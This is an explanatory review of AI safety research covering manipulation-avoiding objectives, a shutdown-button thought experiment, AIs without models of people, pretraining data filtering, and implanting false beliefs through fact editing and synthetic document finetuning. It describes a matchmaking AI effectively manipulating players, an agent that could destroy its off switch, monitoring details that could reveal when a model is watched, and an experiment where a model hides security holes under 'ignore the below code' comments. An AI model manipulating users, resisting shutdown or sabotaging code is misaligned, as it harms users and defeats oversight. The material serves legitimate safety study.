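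An AI that uses Bob's original ratings will leave him alone. This is the simplest version of the path-specific objective, in which preferences stay as they are now. But the same rule is bad for Charlie, who starts out attached to unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that judges its replies by his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

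Ignoring changes in a person's preferences has drawbacks, but so did the alternatives that Carroll and colleagues examined. They compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and each either encouraged influence that the person might not want or was so cautious that in many situations the AI could only do nothing.

### The sword and the mace

A path-specific score depends on forecasting a situation that never happens, in which the agent acts but the delicate state develops as if it hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't measure such effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows what can go wrong when an AI has to learn the forecast from data.

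One example is a mobile game that uses a trick described in a real patent. The game matches a newcomer against a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, blames the loss on the opponent's weapon and buys one. To stop this, the designers tell the matchmaking AI to predict purchases as if the newcomer's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

This works if the game has two equally good swords, one plain and one flashy and expensive. Losing to either teaches the newcomer that swords are useful. When opinions are held fixed, the AI predicts that the newcomer will buy the cheaper sword whichever one defeated them, so it gains nothing by showing off the flashy one.

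If the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword, a newcomer who loses to it comes to overrate maces, but also learns how to fight with one by watching. These two changes always occur together in the AI's data, so the newcomer's opinion and the newcomer's skill explain mace sales equally well. If the AI has settled on skill, holding opinion fixed makes no difference to its predictions, and it keeps matching newcomers against players with maces. Skill then stands in for the opinion that the designers removed, just as the table of electricity bills stood in for the pump in the basement.

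More data may not help much, because players who learn to use the mace without overrating it are rare and probably unusual in other ways. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI might then base its approach to every player on this artist.

The researchers who introduced control incentives agreed that an agent without one can still influence something as a side effect. They renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the problem is worse than a side effect, because an AI like the matchmaker can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the player on purpose.

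Holtman, who also commented on Armstrong and Gorman's post, gave an example in which the method does help. A website suggests up to five articles in a row, and the reader leaves the first time one doesn't appeal. The reader has a 50% chance of following each cat link. The chance is only 40% for the first panda link, but a reader who follows it becomes keen on pandas and follows all the later ones. Five panda articles therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat articles bring about 0.97. An agent that ignores its influence on the reader's opinion calculates only about 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it suggests cats.

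Holtman adds that if every available article changes opinions, the agent will change them whichever article it picks. In the weapons game, designers could hold the newcomer's skill fixed as well as the opinion, and then do the same for any other route they found. Each one they held fixed would make the AI worse at selling weapons, and he points out that choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

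### Ignoring the warning signs

An agent that ignores its effect on something may also ignore useful evidence about it. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's that Farquhar and colleagues later generalised. The agent compares its options as if the ignored thing were fixed, but what it treats as fixed depends on what it usually does. A strategy is optimal if the agent would still choose it after taking the strategy's consequences for the ignored thing as fixed.

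Taylor illustrates this with a shutdown button. The agent's score counts paperclips if nobody presses the button and rewards shutting down if somebody does.

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Actual score | Score if the agent assumes "pressed" | Score if it assumes "not pressed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 |
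| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If the agent always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and on that assumption it would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and it would then do better to shut down. The only strategy it would stick to is choosing between these two at random with equal probability. It then expects 5 points from either, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. The agent leaves the button alone, as its designers wanted, but its actual score is always 0, because it shuts down only when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips only when people do press it and the paperclips don't count.

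A variant from the discussion under Taylor's post lets the agent see in advance whether people will press the button. Somebody tosses a fair coin, and people will press the button if it lands heads. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which counts only if they press the button, or a staple, which counts only if they don't. Suppose a paperclip that counts is worth 3 points and a staple that counts is worth 2. An agent that used the coin to choose would average 2.5 points. Taylor's agent ignores the coin and always makes paperclips, so it averages 1.5.

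One participant thought this was correct behaviour, because the coin matters only through the button. Another answered that when an AI's operators seem about to shut it down, people also want it to take this as a sign that its goal may be wrong and to limit the damage, without trying to influence the operators' decision.

The path-specific objective can avoid this mistake because it lets designers predict the delicate state from what the agent currently observes. If the coin shows heads, they predict that people will press the button, and the agent makes a paperclip. But if designers assume that the state will stay as it is, the agent can still make the mistake.

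### An AI with no concept of people

These methods all require somebody to model what the agent will ignore. Scoring a push as if the person stayed put requires a variable for the person's position. An AI without models of people, of the kind Kumar and Garrabrant want to study, might have no such variable. Without one, the AI in the ice-cream example would detect an obstacle of about 70 kg, shove it aside like a fallen branch and score 10. Its designers could do the path-specific calculation themselves during training, but the AI would then have to learn to tell people from branches.

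Language models already show milder versions of the problem. Some handle toxic text worse if they never saw any in training, and an agent that mistakes a real system for a test may damage it.

Kumar and Garrabrant are mainly concerned with deliberate harm, such as manipulation, but they also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. If a bug made an AI pursue its goal without limit, they would rather the goal were about puzzles than about people, because the worst outcomes depend on information about people. An AI that covered the Earth with puzzle-solving computers might kill everyone, but an AI meant to make people happy might torture them if a programmer mixed up a plus and a minus sign.

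OpenAI had a small accident of this type while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward and of a second term in the formula, and the second reversal kept the model's text fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. It finished training while the researchers were asleep. The model could produce what people disliked so precisely only because it had learned from the ratings what that was.

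Giving an AI good information about human values also exposes it to extortion. If the AI cares about people, someone can threaten them to make it give in. A commenter on *Thoughts on Human Models* objected that this isn't really a risk from bugs, since anyone with goals can be threatened.

None of this protects people from accidents. As one remedy, Kumar and Garrabrant would like to see a measure of side effects that doesn't refer to people, so that an AI could avoid disturbing its surroundings without knowing who lives there. Critics replied that any choice of which disturbances to count depends on people's values. Closing the valve on a hospital's oxygen supply may do more harm than levelling a sand dune, though it moves far less material. A measure strict enough to rule out every catastrophe might also stop the AI from doing anything.

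Keeping such an AI away from the physical world is easier. An AI that proves theorems or works out the shapes of proteins can't directly injure anyone, and people can judge its results before they use them. But those reviewers have to find every danger to people themselves. An AI that designs a transit network without knowing what a hospital is can't warn them that a new line will block the ambulance entrance.

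### Is such an AI worth building?

The main objection in the discussion was that an AI without models of people would be much less useful. Every yes-or-no fact about what people want halves the number of plans that might suit them, so ten independent facts narrow 1,024 plans down to one. The most useful AI will be the one that has learned the most such facts, which means it will have a model of people.

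On this view, AIs that know nothing about people matter only if their builders can accept worse performance. That might happen if the world agreed to hold back more capable systems, or if one group was so far ahead that it could use a limited AI to change the world's situation. The AI would then have to help carry out a plan on that scale without predicting how anyone would react, so people would have to do most of the planning.

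Another commenter supported the research because such an AI would fail in different ways from one that learns human values. Suppose each of three safeguards has a 60% chance of preventing a disaster. The chance that at least one works is about 94% (1 − 0.4³) if they fail independently, but only 60% if they always fail together.

Garrabrant later put more weight on supervision. He thinks it may be possible to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but he sees little hope of telling whether an AI that is thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them. So a ban on thinking about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

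People supervise an AI by judging its reasoning as well as its results, and judging its reasoning teaches it about them. If they judge only its results, it learns less about people but may develop ways of reasoning that they can't follow. Garrabrant accepts that this is a real risk, but considers it different enough from the risk of manipulation that researchers should try to reduce both.

The sceptical researcher who debated this with him agreed that an AI confined to science might be the safer choice while it is only somewhat more capable than people, because it would know too little about them to plot against them. He expected it to be the less safe choice for much more capable systems. Such an AI might want more resources, study the world to get them, and quickly learn enough about people to deceive them. Its makers would never have taught it what they wanted.

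## What does removing a subject from the training data do to a language model?

Developers can test some of these arguments by training one language model on a large body of text and another on the same text without a certain subject, then comparing what the two can do. Researchers have tried this with dangerous biology, medicine, viral proteins, toxic language and writing about AI.

### Dangerous biology

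*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers wanted to minimize what some of these models learned about the biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, such as "pathogen". That removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. Many harmless documents also contain two such terms, so for a weaker filter, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored nearly half of them. The screening took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

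The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio, a public test of fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, so a model can score almost as well without knowing any biology. The researchers discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the model the options together and counts an answer as right only if the model assigns it a higher probability than the alternatives.

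On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but slightly better than models with "circuit breaking", a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a dangerous subject. The researchers saw no overall loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension outside biology.

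They also prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They lacked the facts that had been filtered out but could still use information they were given, so a filtered model with a search engine may be able to answer much of what an unfiltered one can. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the information this way could also read it without the model's help. A company that runs a model on its own servers could filter a subject out of the training data and let only trusted users connect the model to a library on that subject. Circuit breaking, unlike filtering, made models worse at using the abstracts, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination withstood every test.

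### How long does the gap last?

Because the models were open-weight, the researchers also tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring the missing knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an exclusion to last, because in normal use people are far more likely to train a model on unrelated subjects than to deliberately try to restore the missing one.

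*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable text could spend less than $100 to reverse a safeguard that resists 10,000 steps of training. *Deep Ignorance* also says that a few thousand more steps would cost little, but that good data would probably be the main obstacle. The dataset used in that paper and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset might be much harder to put together.

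Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from sentences, without any viral proteins or their close relatives. The models had up to 3 billion parameters. Removing this data made them worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. But training the models on the removed data restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model the computing cost only $47 to $79.

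In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of the training text that a classifier rated most medical, then trained a model of about a billion parameters on the rest. After further training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, the model could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. That is far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the models in *Deep Ignorance* had to answer questions. The *DETER* model probably recovered quickly in part because it was learning how medical papers are written, which is easier than learning medicine.

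Glarou and Jaggi made the gap last longer by also training the model against the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that lowered the probability the model gave to a sample of the removed documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as without those steps. That is still only 0.01% of the text the model had trained on.

All of these figures concern someone who has the missing text and wants to put it back into the model. They matter a great deal for keeping dangerous knowledge from a hostile user, but they are weak evidence about whether a model would fill the gap without that help.

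### Filtering word by word

A mostly harmless document can contain a few sentences that teach a model something its developers wanted to leave out. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Dropping every document with such a sentence would waste a lot of good text, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026).

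One study used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. It tried to keep a language model from learning medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. A classifier identified medical tokens using the words on both sides of each one, because "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also replaced each medical token, so the model never saw it.

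Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. They calculated that training an unfiltered model to predict it as well as their largest filtered model would take about 1/30 of the computing power if that model was trained with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 if it was trained with token removal.

A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in model size, because computing power grows with the square of a model's size when developers increase size and training text in proportion. The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 21 million. That is smaller than the smallest model in the series, so the 7,000 figure presumably depends on extending a trend line. The same calculation for document filtering gives an ordinary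 model with about 330 million parameters.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. When the models wrote answers to people's everyday health questions, token filtering made those answers at least ten times less correct, as rated by another language model. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

The results of filtering depend on how accurately the classifier labels the text. When Rathi and Radford added labelling errors, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Developers with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this lowers the model's performance on everything else.

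### What happens to neighbouring subjects

In multiple-choice tests, Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Among models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss in medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi measured the damage with a more sensitive test, which recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. In the table below, a higher number means that the filtered model gave correct answers a lower probability than an unfiltered model did. All the figures are for their largest models.

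| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and training against the subject | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Both kinds of filtering reduced performance in biology about a third as much as in medicine, and barely affected other subjects. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they made models forget facts about Harry Potter. Some of the loss in biology from filtering, however, may come from the classifier discarding biology text by mistake. Training against medicine reduced performance in medicine much more than filtering did, for a similar loss in biology.

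But that method can go badly wrong. Training algorithms keep running averages of their recent corrections to a model. When Glarou and Jaggi used the same averages for ordinary training and for training against medicine, a small model's error on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. Its error on general text was almost the same either way, so developers who tested only general text would have missed the damage. The extra damage also didn't make the medical knowledge harder to restore.

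### Why didn't the models fill the gap?

In these experiments, larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts than smaller ones did. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues found it for viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also report that Roland and colleagues (2026) saw the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. Under a strong version of the entanglement argument, we would instead expect a model that knows biology, chemistry and the everyday facts of illness to work out much of medicine, and a larger model to work out more.

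One likely reason is that much of medicine consists of facts that nobody could derive from other knowledge. If a trial compares two plausible drugs and finds that one damages the liver, a model trained without the trial report has little chance of predicting which one, however well it answers other questions about the liver.

Training also does little to make a model fill such a gap. A stand-in model forms when it improves predictions, as it did for "City 50337", but filtering medicine removes most of the passages that medical knowledge would help to predict. Rathi and Radford's results with two versions of token filtering fit this explanation. In one version, the models could still read medical words, which could help them predict the rest of the text. Restoring those models' medical knowledge took only about a quarter as much further training as it did when the words were removed.

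So models don't always rebuild what their developers leave out. But larger filtered models can still get better at the missing subject, even as the gap between them and unfiltered models widens. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins made 36% as much progress as unfiltered models in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Someone worried about misuse needs to know how much the filtered model can do, which the gap doesn't measure.

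The effect also varied by virus family. Most of the drop in the largest protein model's performance came from retroviruses, the family on which unfiltered models did best. Filtering barely changed predictions about mutations for the family that includes influenza. A filter can't remove much ability if the unfiltered models learned little from the viral data, and an average over all viruses hides these differences between families.

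Several tests that would be harder for filtering remain to be done:

- The language models were small and answered without long reasoning. Today's best systems can work on a problem for hours and look things up, so they might derive or find facts that a small model lacks. Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that filtering might stop improving with scale and begin to fail, if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.
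- Medicine is a broad subject with a vocabulary of its own. The knowledge that makes a weapon possible may be a small part of biology and use the same words as the rest.
- Rathi and Radford used models far more capable than the ones they were training to label the text. A developer training the most capable model in the world would have no better model to do the labelling.

We can learn little from these experiments about an AI without a model of people, because no classifier could separate people from the rest of web text the way it can separate medical words.

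### Teaching a model to refuse

Removing a subject from the training data doesn't teach a model to recognize the gap. When asked about health, Rathi and Radford's models rarely responded that they didn't know. One answered that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another implied that dry lips might be a symptom of heart disease. A person who trusted these answers would be worse off than one who got no answer, so developers still have to teach a filtered model when to decline.

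Removing a subject might make it harder to teach a model to refuse questions about it, since the model may not recognise them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

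Their proposed explanation is that the first model could treat unfamiliarity as a signal to refuse. Medical words looked unlike anything in its training data, so it only had to learn to refuse whenever they appeared. The other model had presumably seen many of the same words in documents that passed the filter, so those words were a less reliable signal.

A model that recognizes a missing subject by its unfamiliarity has trouble drawing fine distinctions within that subject. Rathi and Radford could use the internal activity of filtered models to tell medical text from other text almost as well as with an unfiltered model, but they had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it discuss headaches and refuse to discuss epidemics.

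### Toxic language

Experiments with toxic text gave the opposite result. Rathi and Radford report that three teams (Longpre et al., 2024; Li et al., 2025; Maini et al., 2025) found that models which had seen less toxic text produced less of it but were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. Longpre's and Li's teams also found that these models were worse at recognising toxic text. *Deep Ignorance* reports that in Li's and Maini's experiments, filtered models with safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate into misbehaving than unfiltered models with the same training. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers also tested Maini's models themselves and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to retraining.

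Li and Maini's teams concluded that a model sometimes has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. This is often true of people too. A child who doesn't know that a word is an insult may repeat it innocently, while an adult who knows what it means can choose not to.

That account can't cover every case, because models that never learned dangerous biology were better protected. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that removing knowledge differs from removing a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained without those documents can't produce it. Rudeness requires no special information, so a model trained on novels and arguments has the words and grammar to be rude even if a filter has removed the worst examples.

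Rathi and Radford give a slightly different explanation, based on what a model can recognise. "You pig" contains only words that could appear in an article about farming, so a model can't identify the insult by looking for unfamiliar words. It has to judge the context, which it learns to do from examples of insults.

The two explanations agree about viruses and insults but differ on precise facts in everyday words, such as the times at which a prison's guards change shifts. The knowledge account implies that a filter could remove these facts. The recognition account implies that it would be hard to train the filtered model to refuse questions about them. None of these experiments tested such a subject, so both explanations remain plausible guesses. The International AI Safety Report (2026) cautiously reaches the same conclusion, that filtering seems to work better against broad fields of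 knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

### Text about AI

Writing about AI includes technical descriptions of how people monitor AI systems, as well as many stories in which a machine deceives its makers or refuses to let them switch it off. A language model that learns to speak as an AI assistant might take its idea of how an assistant behaves from those stories.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained one model on ordinary text. For a second, they removed most discussion of AI and every depiction of a hostile machine they could find, including those in science fiction, which took out 9.3% of the main training data. They trained a third and a fourth on the ordinary text plus invented material, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved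 well in one model's material and badly in the other's.

The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table gives each model's share of bad choices before any chatbot training. The invented material covered situations like those in the first column but not those in the second.

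| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the invented material | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Little discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even though the model trained on those examples had also read all the usual stories about hostile machines. Combining the two worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Good examples are also more practical, because developers can add them near the end of training, while a filter has to be in place from the start.

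Tice and colleagues think the invented stories work better than leaving the subject out of the training data because the stories often describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it. A model trained on almost nothing about AIs in such situations has no basis for recognizing what is at stake, much like a model that has never seen an insult.

All the models then received the same further training in helpfulness and safety. Surprisingly, the model trained on additional stories about badly behaved AIs then made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to target later. The model trained on good examples still made far fewer bad choices than either. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary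 text.

The side effects on ability were small. Average scores on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 48% with filtering, and to between 45% and 47% with good examples, depending on when the researchers added them. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be chance. The measure of behaviour is a bigger weakness, because choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. These models were too limited to be tested on long tasks.

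Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering some text about AI, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when it is being watched. Filtering seems able to remove precise facts like these. Rathi and Radford also expect their results to extend to such material, but neither team tested this.

### What developers filter now

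Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers include some data filtering in their safety work. *Deep Ignorance* reported in 2025 that several developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had published exactly what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter had worked.

Developers of specialised biology models have been more open about removing data. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for an open version of the protein model ESM3 leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Filtering is the usual safeguard for these models, but the experiment on viral proteins suggests that it protects only against people who lack the removed data or don't bother to add it back.

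Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a general open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters, over 70 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The company removed duplicates, sexual and other unsuitable content, and personal data from the training text, but put off filtering for individual kinds of harm until future models. On a text-only test of practical virology, Beam answered 52% of the questions correctly, while human experts scored 21.1%.

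Reflection relies mainly on training Beam to refuse harmful requests to prevent misuse. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of them. Maiwald and colleagues point out that further training can easily undo safeguards such as refusal training. Reflection nevertheless rated the biological risk of releasing Beam as limited, because comparable open models were already available.

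## Can false beliefs or forgetting be trained into a finished model?

Data filtering only works if it starts before training. A developer with a finished model can instead edit a single fact, train the model on texts that treat a falsehood as true, or train it to forget.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Fact-editing methods treat a fact as a link between a subject and an object, such as the Eiffel Tower and Paris. AlphaEdit, one of the best of these methods, uses the model's internal activity at the last word of the subject as a key. It then adjusts the model's weights so that this key retrieves a new object, such as Chicago.

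Suppose someone asks the edited model what time it is at the tower when it is noon in London. The answer is 1 p.m. if the tower is in Paris and, for most of the year, 6 a.m. if it is in Chicago. If the edit had changed the tower's location consistently, the model would answer 6 a.m., but it may well answer "Chicago" when asked for the city and "1 p.m." when asked for the time. One reason is that the key also contains information about the words before the subject, so a differently worded question can produce a key that the edit didn't change. Another is that the training text mentions the tower alongside the Seine, the euro and the French language, and the edit leaves those associations as they were.

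Cohen and colleagues (2023) called such consequences "ripple effects" and found that the editing methods of the time failed to produce them consistently. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found the same weakness in AlphaEdit. They broke a detailed false story into single-sentence edits and applied them all. The edits often implanted one aspect of the story, but the model didn't connect it to the rest. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help.

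Part of the problem was how much context to put in each sentence. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't link this fact to the others. But a sentence that names the state, the year and the subject of the vote ties the edit to those extra words as well as to the amendment.

Even a perfect editing tool would need to know what else to change, and a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Chicago" doesn't specify that. If somebody moved the tower to Chicago last year, its time zone is different but it still went up in Paris in 1889. If it has always been in Chicago, the history books are wrong too. Hase and colleagues (2024) point out that this is the old philosophical problem of how to revise beliefs rationally, and they compare edited models with an ideal reasoner that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. If such a reasoner learns that the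 tower is in Chicago, it might think there is a 95% chance that somebody moved it and a 5% chance that the history books are wrong. It should then switch completely to Chicago time but remain 95% sure that the tower was built in Paris.

### Inventing a world where the falsehood is true

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) supplies the missing guidance by training a model on many invented texts that all describe the same false world. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes the method. The researchers start with a long description of a world in which the falsehood is true. In one such world, bakers use frozen butter in cakes and bake them at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model lists the key facts of this world and the documents that might mention them, such as textbook chapters or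 news articles. It then writes these documents and revises them to remove contradictions. Finally, the researchers train the target model to predict the documents, just as it learned to predict ordinary web pages.

The description of the world can include details that a single edit leaves open. For example, one of the falsehoods is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The description can specify whether this changes the length of the year or something else keeps it the same.

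Slocum and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 per falsehood to generate. Models typically began to adopt a falsehood after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Documents that only paraphrased a description of a world where the falsehood is true were enough to make a model repeat it when asked directly, but models trained on varied documents used the falsehood in other reasoning much more often. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, or removing every sign of authority, made almost no difference.

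SDF can also teach things that aren't false. Anthropic uses it to train its Claude models on invented documents that fit the company's written principles for how Claude should behave.

### Which falsehoods take hold?

A model that has learned to say "450°F" may only be repeating a phrase, so Wang and colleagues count a model as believing something if it behaves consistently with that belief in a wide range of situations. Even this is hard to check, and *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of their work, calls measurement the core problem because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs.

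Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model held a belief by testing whether the model used it in related reasoning, whether it survived a challenge, and whether the model represented it internally like a truth. They implanted 24 falsehoods, usually one at a time, in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The results for SDF depended heavily on how plausible the falsehood was.

| Type of falsehood | Example | Used in related tasks? | Survives a challenge? | Can a detector tell it from a truth? |
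|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Yes | Yes | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Often not | Yes |

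The researchers tested related reasoning with tasks that depended on a falsehood without mentioning it. A model trained on the false baking advice might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. SDF models usually applied the falsehood. One trained to accept inverse cube gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit failed to produce this kind of indirect change.

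Models given the falsehood in their instructions also did well on these tasks, but they abandoned it under pressure. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, argue against the falsehood over four turns. The SDF models mostly stuck to the falsehood and often defended it with details from the invented documents. Models told to pretend that a falsehood was true also did well until they had to examine their own reasoning, so the SDF models were probably doing more than pretending.

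Longer reasoning didn't help the models find the truth either. The researchers implanted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions. It switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one of them, it noted that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. But the researchers limited the reasoning to 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. Slocum and colleagues suspect that today's training doesn't reward models for questioning their own firm beliefs, and that future training may.

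*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make implanted beliefs easy to switch on and off. The researchers trained a model to treat whatever appeared in a marked part of its prompt as true. This worked better than putting the falsehood in an ordinary model's prompt. But the model abandoned the belief in conversation more easily than models given ordinary SDF, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single falsehood.

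### Looking for the truth inside the model

A model's answers might hide what it represents internally, so both teams also used truth probes. A probe reads the list of numbers h that the model computes at the end of a statement and calculates a weighted sum, w · h + b. A positive result means "true" and a negative one means "false". One simple way to get the weights is to subtract the average of h over false statements from its average over true ones:

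w = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false)

Wang and colleagues built such a probe from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. It was also about 95% accurate on simple statements about cities and numbers. In models trained with SDF, the probe tended to classify the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts those falsehoods replaced as false.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test. They implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model and added 20 subjects they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate truth from falsehood, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. Because they had implanted truths too, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which subjects came from invented documents. It still caught most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones.

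The model may still have believed the falsehoods it represented differently. The probe relied partly on features linked to hypothetical situations and to how normal a statement sounds, and the invented documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do. But if a simple weighted sum is enough to detect the difference, a capable model might learn to use that difference too.

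### Does plausibility protect a falsehood?

The pattern in the table fits the entanglement argument. Dustin Johnson's decision about a golf tour affects little else, whereas the law of gravity affects orbits, tides and every physics textbook in the model's training data. Wang and colleagues' blatant falsehoods, the category that models believed least, included the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. That claim resembles Yudkowsky's example of teaching a system that 222 + 222 = 555.

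Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to the false answer before training partly predicted how well SDF would work. It explained about 60% of the variation between falsehoods on most of their measures. A developer could therefore check in advance whether SDF is likely to work for a planned falsehood, though the falsehood needed for safety may not be one to which the model already assigns a high probability.

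Beliefs could also be deep in one situation and shallow in another. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised the truth when it saw both laws described side by side. For some purposes, a shallow belief is enough. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security holes in the code it wrote, and implanted the belief that human reviewers always ignore code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model almost always recognised the falsehood when it had to choose between the false account and the true one, but it still sometimes put such comments in its code, where they could lead an inspector to the sabotage. Putting the falsehood in the prompt also worked in this simple test.

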